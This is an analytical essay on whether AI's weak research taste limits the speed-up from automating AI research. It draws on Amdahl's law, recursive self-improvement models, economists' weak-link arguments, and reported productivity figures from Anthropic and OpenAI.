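Redwood Research's Greenblatt argues both sides. He expects large gains from fast engineers with middling taste. He also imagines an AI that does every easily checked task a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than current models at anything else. He expects this AI would still speed up research massively, probably by a route quite different from today's, such as finding huge improvements through small experiments alone.

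He deliberately chose an absurdly large factor, a trillion. The example shows that Amdahl's assumption of a fixed mix of work must fail at some point, because a laboratory would reorganise its research around whatever work now took almost no effort, but it doesn't show that this happens at a factor of ten or a hundred. For realistic factors, he expects that AI which was excellent only at easily checked tasks needing no new ideas would speed up research moderately before something else became the bottleneck.

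When small experiments show too little about large models, a laboratory has to make the most of a few expensive runs. Greenblatt thinks an AI that did this better than the best experts would speed up research massively, perhaps enough to automate it fully. But he equates that ability with excellent taste, so quantity can't replace it.

Newman described both outcomes in an earlier post, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. In his slow scenario, AI handles the well-defined parts of research but produces none of the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, and it only doubles the productivity of the people looking for them. In his fast scenario, human creativity is still a bottleneck, but AI lets people run so many experiments that they make important discoveries by luck.

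Luck of this kind requires a way to recognise a discovery. Newman observes in his exchange with Greenblatt that a laboratory can use speed to make up for lower quality by generating and testing many candidates, provided it can identify the best one. An AI that picks a useful experiment one time in twenty can match a researcher who picks one in five by running four times as many, but only if the results make clear which ones were useful. If the results are ambiguous, somebody has to interpret four times as many, which also takes taste. Running more experiments therefore makes up for poor taste best where checks are easy and reliable, and worst in the uncheckable part of research, where taste is most needed.

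### People choosing for many agents

A laboratory can have AI execute the research while people spend all their time choosing what to work on and interpreting the results. A researcher who used to spend a fifth of the week on choosing and interpreting could then direct five projects at once. Amdahl's law gives the same maximum speed-up of 5 if 80% of the work is checkable and AI does that part infinitely fast. All five projects also need computing power. If there is only enough for two, the researcher can use the spare time to choose those two more carefully.

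The limit would be higher if agents needed less attention. On his large software projects, Greenblatt expected substantial benefits from a person giving the agents about 15 minutes of advice every day or so, because many of their mistakes were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. At that rate, one person could advise 32 projects in an eight-hour day. That number is almost certainly too high for research, because his projects came with reliable tests and he found that agents weren't very good at acting on advice.

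The AI Futures Model allows for some human help. In the model, AI replaces only researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so an AI with poor taste doesn't make the company worse off. The model then averages the taste of everyone left. This probably undervalues the best researchers, because in a real laboratory a few people with excellent taste can set the direction for everyone else, including any number of AI agents. The forecasters wanted to replace the average but ran out of time, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't really cover people and AI combining their judgment.

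People can therefore greatly reduce how much AI's lack of taste slows research, as Anthropic expects. This works best while AI makes research five or ten times faster. If AI made it a hundred times faster, each person would have to make a hundred times as many decisions in the same time, and would either become the bottleneck or start approving the agents' suggestions without much thought.

### Feedback loops

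All these delays assume that AI speeds up research by a fixed factor. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the factor itself grows, and anything that weakens this loop costs more time than Amdahl's law implies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. The condition is

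$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares the growth of software efficiency, $g_A$, with the growth of research effort, $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, so the term equals 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how much capabilities improve as software becomes more efficient. They put it at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the loop to continue, those 7 points must enable AI to triple research effort. This requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to be at least 0.15, or about 15% more research effort for each additional point on the index.

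The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point. Even this is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain and research needs more than labour.

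However, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft. They say the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of capabilities on the rate of software progress.

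If AI can do only some parts of research, for instance because it lacks taste, human labour becomes scarce and each further point adds less research effort. The calculation doesn't model taste separately; Cunningham and colleagues leave that to future work.

They do show how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose that building a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the efficiency of each, so that overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

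$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If both start at 2, then $A$ is 1. Suppose AI can improve only the second process. Making it ten times as efficient raises $A$ to 1.8, and a hundred times as efficient raises $A$ to 1.98, but no improvement to that process can raise $A$ above 2. Amdahl's law gives the same numbers with a share of one half. The company would see rapid progress for a while and might mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

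Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and least where it takes many, such as in designing new architectures. We would therefore expect a spurt of this kind if AI improved only at checkable work. Its length would depend on how much the checkable part could still improve. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double that efficiency, whereas other parts of the process have improved by several orders of magnitude and may improve further.

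### If taste stays fixed

In the AI Futures Model, improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate. If throughput and training compute stay constant and taste doubles $m$ times for each doubling of software efficiency $S$, the growth rate of $S$ is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. When $m$ is greater than $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The probability of this is 38% under Lifland's choice of parameters. If taste never improves, $m$ is zero, and progress slows unless throughput grows.

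How much fixed taste slows progress therefore depends heavily on throughput. The next table shows how long software takes to become 16 times as efficient, calculated from the model's equation for software progress. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\beta$ is 1, and taste, throughput and efficiency all start at 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Taste | Constant throughput | Throughput doubling every year |
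|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 30 years | 4.4 years |
| Fixed at 1 | 15 years | 3.5 years |
| Doubles whenever efficiency quadruples | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| Doubles whenever efficiency doubles | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |

With constant throughput, halving taste doubles the time, and taste that never improves costs many years compared with taste that does. If throughput doubles every year, halving taste can never cost more than one year, because a year later the laboratory is running twice as many experiments. Fixed taste then costs one or two years compared with improving taste. (The numbers illustrate how the equation works and are not forecasts, since the true value of $\beta$ could be quite different.)

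Throughput could plausibly double every year for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If one company's computing power grew that fast and the company had plenty of coding labour, its throughput would slightly more than double each year, after the AI Futures Model's allowance for diminishing returns. Shortages of electricity or money could end this growth, and poor taste would then slow research much more.

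*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about bottlenecks. It simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In its simulation, economic growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But doing all software research includes making the choices that require taste, so the simulation applies only once AI can make them. The disagreement is about how long that will take.

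METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model based on the AI Futures Model but with deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. The researcher who built it suspects that growth in computing power and automation would produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste. However, the automated share of research rises above 99% in the model, which assumes that AI learns to do nearly everything researchers do. An AI that only matched people at choosing experiments could meet that assumption. If AI stayed much worse than people at this, they would still have to do more than 1% of the work. If they had to do 5%, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from automation to a factor of 20.

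## What the laboratories' own work shows so far

Anthropic and OpenAI offer a test of these calculations, because agents there now write much of the code and run many of the experiments while people decide what to study. If the need for judgment held back little of the work, research at these companies should be moving several times as fast as it would without AI. The gain so far seems smaller, though nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and AI models produced some of the ratings in it.

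### Eight times the code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an older figure of 50% for new code at Google.

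The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much faster the company works. Three of Anthropic's other figures come closer:

| Measure | Period and comparison | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Code records |
| Output per person in the research teams | March 2026, compared with working without AI | About 4 times | Median answer in a poll of 130 employees |
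| Speed of AI research | August 2026, compared with working without AI | Less than 2 times | Anthropic's own assessment |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

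These figures can all be roughly right. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. It also thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its employees' estimate. Making half of the work eight times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

Some of the extra code probably adds little. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each line of code requires as much of that other work as before. If coding took no time, they could do twice as much of the other work, and so produce at most twice as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR describes this limit in an analysis of the eightfold figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Under this limit, code output could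 rise eightfold only if the other work originally took at most an eighth of engineers' time. If it took more, either AI has made the other work faster too, or engineers now produce code that they wouldn't have thought worth the effort before.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of code that nobody would otherwise have written, so the company didn't gain four years of research.

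### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February.

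The rating runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at level 5, AI would also notice the problem, decide what work it required, and test and deploy the solution. Claude hasn't reached level 5 in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

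"Leads" therefore describes how a task gets done, not who chose it. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model scores badly on a benchmark and then reads the finished analysis, Claude has led the task, even though the researcher decided the low score was worth investigating.

The underlying change may also have been smaller than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about two thirds was at level 3, one step short of "leads". When so many tasks are just below a threshold, a modest improvement in reliability can move a large share of them above it. The figure could rise as abruptly again without Claude getting any better at choosing what to do.

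Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that overrates AI's contribution could inflate every month's figure. A steady bias would distort the trend less than the monthly figures, provided Anthropic rated all the months the same way.

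Another of Anthropic's figures seems to bear more directly on judgment. It covers tasks without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of these without correction, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Again, a copy of Claude judged the results. In the company's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two or three days.

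That task was open-ended because nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but the result was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or didn't. A high success rate at such tasks shows that agents can work out a method. It is much weaker evidence that they can do work whose results are hard to assess, such as deciding whether an experiment supports a hypothesis.

### OpenAI's research intern

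On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, an intern needs little research taste, because someone else chooses and specifies the task. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

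At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays, up from less than one before June.

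eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a bad idea add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving the problem.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for both short and long tasks. But over six months, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

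Even if the agents had succeeded at all of these tasks, they would have completed fewer than half without help. Assuming that longer tasks are no easier, their unaided time horizon at a 50% success rate was therefore below eight hours. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI's agents, because the six months include older models and some agents might have succeeded without the help they received. Still, it suggests that real research tasks are harder for agents to complete alone than METR's test tasks, as Greenblatt also estimated.

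The writer Ramez Naam went further in September, concluding that the unaided time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. If so, agents have become more successful largely by working with people who notice and correct their mistakes. Anthropic's figure, which rose steeply to 76%, seems to contradict this because it counts only sessions without corrections. But the two results are hard to compare because OpenAI sorted tasks by expected length and Anthropic by how open-ended they were, and the companies used different models as judges.

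OpenAI's success rates also leave out every task whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. This is sensible, but it probably removes many of the hard-to-check tasks, so the improvement may be mostly on checkable ones.

### Decisions that people still make

To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification, which divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents produced more output in every group in August than in January, and their output grew notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

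However, share of output is a poor measure of planning. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the next project takes thousands of lines. Even if agents made every major decision at OpenAI, planning might account for very little of their text.

OpenAI's description of who makes decisions is better evidence. The company reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. According to Kanke's summary, METR, an outside assessor, examined the risks from agents inside four leading laboratories and found no evidence that any of them depended on agents to choose its research agenda or decide its budget.

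That assessment is probably the Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, which METR's *Featured Research* lists. If so, it describes the laboratories before most of the growth that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported. OpenAI's account of its own researchers in September suggests that the division remained after that growth, at least at OpenAI.

A company might keep these decisions for people even if agents could make them well. Managers have to answer for a budget, and a laboratory may not want to let a system it can't fully trust choose what its successor learns. Agents can also influence an agenda without setting it, for instance by summarising the results a researcher uses to make the next decision. METR's finding therefore shows what laboratories delegate, but it is only indirect evidence of what agents can do.

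### Why output has grown faster than progress

Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, have produced far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. A lack of judgment could still explain the gap between eight times the code and less than twice the research speed, because choosing among ideas also takes taste. An AI that could reliably discard the worst nine ideas in ten would be a great help, even if it couldn't come up with ideas itself.

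According to a comment on Kwa's analysis, a team that can write code more easily may test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The code records then show more work, but little more of it reaches users.

Human review is a simpler explanation. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as agents write more code. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. That is useful, but not enough for a laboratory to replace its human reviewers.

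Reviewers look for problems that the tests miss, and a trustworthy learned judge could do much of this reading for them. Weak learned judges may therefore be slowing engineering as well as research. The volume of work makes the problem worse, because people could not read all of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check the agents' actions for safety and pass about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people.

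Computing power is also scarce. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents don't account for all of the increase. The shortage is easier to see in what happened after August 7, when OpenAI restricted the use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, following preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

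Together, these figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run as soon as processors became free. With such a long queue, agents that write experiments faster will mostly make it longer. But the quick substitution doesn't show how valuable the other experiments were. If they were mediocre, better judgment would have got more out of the same processors.

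Slow adoption may be hiding some of the acceleration. OpenAI's agents only began working more hours than its researchers in the summer, and its heaviest users still spend about twelve times as much on agents as the median researcher. Faster work in July may not lead to a better model until months later. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that research will speed up as the heavy users' habits spread, even if the models stay the same. Chan and colleagues likewise expect limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work to dampen any acceleration.

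Ordinary software companies help separate these explanations, because most can find out whether a change worked without waiting for a huge training run. In July 2026, He and colleagues described a firm where pull requests (proposed code changes) had doubled. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

There is thus a large gap between activity and finished products even where processors for experiments are not the main constraint. This makes it more plausible that review, judgment and slow adoption explain part of the gap at AI companies too. The comparison is loose, since a release may contain more improvements than before, in which case the 30% figure would understate the gain. Software companies may also lack customers for more releases, whereas an AI company can nearly always use a better model.

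### What outsiders have been able to check

The companies reported all these figures themselves, except for those from METR and the two software studies. A company could gain from high figures, which attract investors and staff, or from low ones, because rapid automation alarms regulators. Anthropic's reporting is somewhat more credible because it published the less-than-twofold estimate alongside much more striking numbers.

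In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A survey of how employees used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Earlier research by METR had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The poll of 130 employees in March may have some of the same faults. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A laboratory where people make the choices and agents do nearly everything else would be an example of this.

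Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, which could show which explanation is right. If review is the bottleneck, researchers who save time on coding should be spending it reading the agents' work. If computing power is the main limit, they should be spending it waiting for experiments, and if judgment is, they should be spending more time choosing and interpreting experiments.

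METR later examined internal evidence of this general kind at Anthropic, but little of it is public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had informed them most, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it even with the full records.

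## Whether automating AI research is enough for transformative AI

Anthropic says AI has made its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. The argument's first premise is that if AI eventually did nearly all of this research, that would be enough to bring about transformative AI. This could happen in two ways. On the two-step route, AI that is good at checkable work takes over AI research, and the automated researchers then find ways to train AI for everything else, including hard-to-check tasks. On the direct route, cheap software and engineering transform the world by themselves, even if AI never learns good judgment.

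### The two-step route

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and it wouldn't need to be able to do every job. If it were as good as people at making more PASTA, new ideas would lead to more automated researchers, who would have more ideas. Computers already help with research, but Karnofsky argued that this feedback loop doesn't begin while people have to do part of the work, because the number of people grows slowly.

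PASTA has to choose what to study, and Karnofsky did not expect companies to build it from checkable tasks alone. In his simplest sketch, an AI reads papers and designs experiments while a panel of people rates how much it is advancing science. He called this wildly impractical and expected AI judges to do much of the rating. One judge could rate a paper's originality from its later citations, and those ratings could be used to train a second judge to assess originality from the text. Judges like these could then be used to train another AI to write papers. Tong and colleagues' citation predictor is close to what he described.

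Karnofsky's learned judges help to create the automated researcher, whereas on the two-step route the researcher comes first and discovers how to make good judges or do without them. But if this researcher can do everything a human researcher does, it already has research taste, and we still need to explain how it acquired that taste. If it can do only the checkable work, people still choose the experiments, and the second step is ordinary research with much faster assistants.

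How long the second step takes then depends on how far people were from a solution. A reader commenting on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applied this reasoning to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. The reader imagined that people alone would need another 5 to 15 years to solve it, but that this might shrink to 1 to 3 years with AI that did all the coding and was fairly good at interpreting experiments.

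Those numbers require research to go five times as fast, so by Amdahl's law AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work. At Anthropic's present speed, a problem that would take people ten years would still take more than five.

Automated researchers also have to recognise a solution when they find one. For continual learning this is fairly easy, because a tester can give a model an unfamiliar job and count how many examples it needs to learn it. Testing a new method for training research taste requires a trustworthy measure of taste, and the existing measures disagree. Automated researchers trying to solve the problem of training on tasks that cannot be checked would therefore face the same problem in their own work.

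Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents did far better than people at finding ways to train a model from unreliable labels, which is encouraging because this is a version of the problem of learning from a poor judge. However, the agents could get every attempt scored.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects the second step to go quickly. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that fully automated research would produce AI that needs orders of magnitude less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including those needed to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture chips. If she is right, a handful of corrections from an expert might teach an AI a task for which no company could afford thousands of rewards. But this is a forecast, not evidence that automated researchers would discover how to build such AI.

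### The direct route

Suppose the second step fails and AI remains excellent only at checkable work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give reasons to expect a modest effect on the economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. If $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

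where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. The scarcest task is then a "weak link": even with unlimited amounts of everything else, output can't exceed the amount of that one task.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula gives the same results as Amdahl's law. If software accounts for 2% of the value of output and suddenly becomes unlimited, output is multiplied by $1/0.98$, a rise of about 2%. If all checkable work together accounts for 30%, making it unlimited raises output by 43%. That would be a very large gain, but the industrial revolution eventually raised output many times over.

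Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this is much too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because he expects automation to come sooner. He is therefore not predicting that growth will explode while most of the weak links remain.

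The direct route should be easiest to see in software, because so much of the work is easy to check. Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised software releases far less than it had raised coding activity. In other office work, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes AI's economic impact as muted.

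Medical research is much harder to check. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett considered 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that an AI could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, but only one of the five most important. The table shows some of these tasks and, in the last column, what checking each would require.

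| Task | Importance out of 100 | Reasoning alone is enough, according to Erdil and Barnett | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms | 91 | No | Experiments on cells, animals or patients |
| Planning studies of a disease | 87 | No | Carrying out the study, and perhaps repeating it |
| Analysing tissue samples | 87 | No | An independent test of the same sample |
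| Standardising drug doses | 82 | Yes | Patients' responses to the doses |
| Writing grant applications | 75 | Yes | A funder's decision |
| Using equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No | Measuring a sample with known properties |

The last two columns often differ. Working out a standard dose takes only reasoning, but checking whether it is right requires giving it to patients. Operating a microscope takes hands, but a robot could practise on known samples and receive a reliable reward. Medicine therefore has two separate obstacles, physical work and results that are hard to check, and solving robotics would remove only the first.

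In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that developers of self-driving cars have to test them on real roads to find out how they fail, that collecting the data takes time, and that people may not want to be test subjects. If designing a drug takes a year and testing it takes two, an AI that designs it in a day reduces the total only from three years to two. AI can sometimes replace laboratory work with computation, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins, but someone still has to test whether a drug makes patients better.

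The direct route is more plausible for harm than for growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while delaying the benefits, because damage to a single link can be very harmful. Someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Hacking is also easy to check, since the attacker soon knows whether a break-in worked. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends on the size of the change, so a large enough catastrophe would qualify.

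### Patel's objection: learning on the job

In a December 2025 essay, Patel challenges the strategy of training skills one by one. AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near if they won't. He defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Either way, he thinks progress in RLVR is little reason to expect AGI soon.

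He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and that a company could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this reply misses that the biologist is valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each judgment she makes. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every day she makes a hundred other small judgments that depend on where she works. Her task may be checkable in principle, but it is too small and too specific to her laboratory to justify building the check.

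He gives robotics as another example. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry. He concludes that the missing part is an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does.

Patel calls the two-step route "super implausible". People have been looking for this algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that automated researchers who can't learn as well as children will find it. He also argues that a company doesn't need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate its best researcher. Companies train such skills anyway, and he takes this as a sign that they expect models to remain poor at learning on the job.

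He also rejects the idea that businesses are just slow to adopt AI. Companies hire people all the time, and an AI with human abilities would be easier to hire because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI companies' revenue at roughly a ten-thousandth of what human-level AI would earn.

The inference from PowerPoint is the weakest part of the case. A company can teach its models office skills because customers will pay for them now, then spend the money on automating research. The revenue gap may also close quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would close in four years, though the group expects growth to slow soon.

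The reader who commented on Patel's essay offered two further replies. A model may be able to learn a job by taking notes and consulting them, without changing its parameters. A company's agents could also learn collectively. When they find that they lack a skill, thousands of them could build a training environment for it and add the skill to the next model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for a skill like winning a war, which an AI can't practise in a thousand separate wars. Choosing full-scale training runs has the same problem.

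These replies suggest a possibility between Patel's two, that models might be poor at learning on the job but have enough trained skills to do most AI research. His argument about timing doesn't account for this possibility, which is a serious gap. But the possibility doesn't answer his point about the biologist, whose employer needs an AI that can learn the laboratory's habits from a few remarks.

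An AI that could learn continually might acquire research taste as junior researchers do, by working with better researchers, without any reward on hard-to-check tasks. Improving learned judges would then matter much less than improving how the AI learns. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks continual learning could take 5 to 10 years to reach human level after its first versions appear.

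### Erdil and Barnett's objection: value outside research

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work rose about 1.9% a year. They attribute roughly 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

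They reach a similar conclusion even if research explains all growth in productivity beyond what capital and labour contribute, an assumption they reject. Published estimates would then imply that output rises with research spending to the power 0.3 and with labour to the power 0.6, so doubling research spending would raise output by 23% and doubling labour would raise it by 52%. They conclude that an AI able to do both research and other work would create far more value by working throughout the economy than by doing research alone.

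They also think that AI will take over most ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, the reverse of "first automate science, then automate everything else". The medical scientist in their example has to handle samples, coordinate with other people and manage long projects, as well as reason. In their view, an AI that could do all of this could already do a great many jobs that are less varied.

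AI research could be an exception, because better AI can improve AI. Erdil and Barnett think a self-sustaining software loop would be about as likely as not if it needed only researchers' effort. But it also needs experiments, which require computing power. Economists have estimated that $\sigma$, the ease of substituting between labour and capital, is 0.7 in American manufacturing. If the same value applied to researchers and computing power, with equal weight on each, unlimited research labour could speed up research only about fivefold. The AI Futures Model's factor of 87 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.87. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that no good estimate exists for AI research.

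A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research before other office work:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first automated workers are expensive.
- Research depends on its best ideas, so an AI that is brilliant occasionally and wrong often could still be useful. A surgeon with that record could not.
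- Few regulations require a human to do AI research.
- The companies understand this work better than any other and have years of records to train on.

Tolerating mistakes works only if the laboratory can recognise its best ideas. Still, the list shows that a medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, who works at a computer. Another argument in the reply is that governments may care more about national power than total growth, and so prioritise AI, chip design and weapons.

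A more basic reply is that Erdil and Barnett's shares of growth don't determine what comes first. Automated AI research could produce AI that can do most jobs, and most of the value could then come from those jobs, as they predict. The first premise requires only the first of these steps to happen soon. Their doubt about the software loop does challenge the premise. If that loop stalls for lack of computing power, companies will need more chips and power plants, and AI can speed up building them only by spreading through the economy.

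Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology which fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. Raising growth from 2% to 5% a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to 14. If that pace lasted, it might count as transformative. But fully automating research would include research in medicine and all the other fields where results are hard to check.

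### What the forecasts measure

Forecasts for "automating AI research" differ partly because the phrase has several meanings. Cotra distinguishes three milestones:

- Adequacy: without any people, AI could still make some progress, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow the work down more than losing all the people.
- Supremacy: the work would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner only holds a computer back.

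She applies each one to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. In spring 2026 she thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in research but wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it had.

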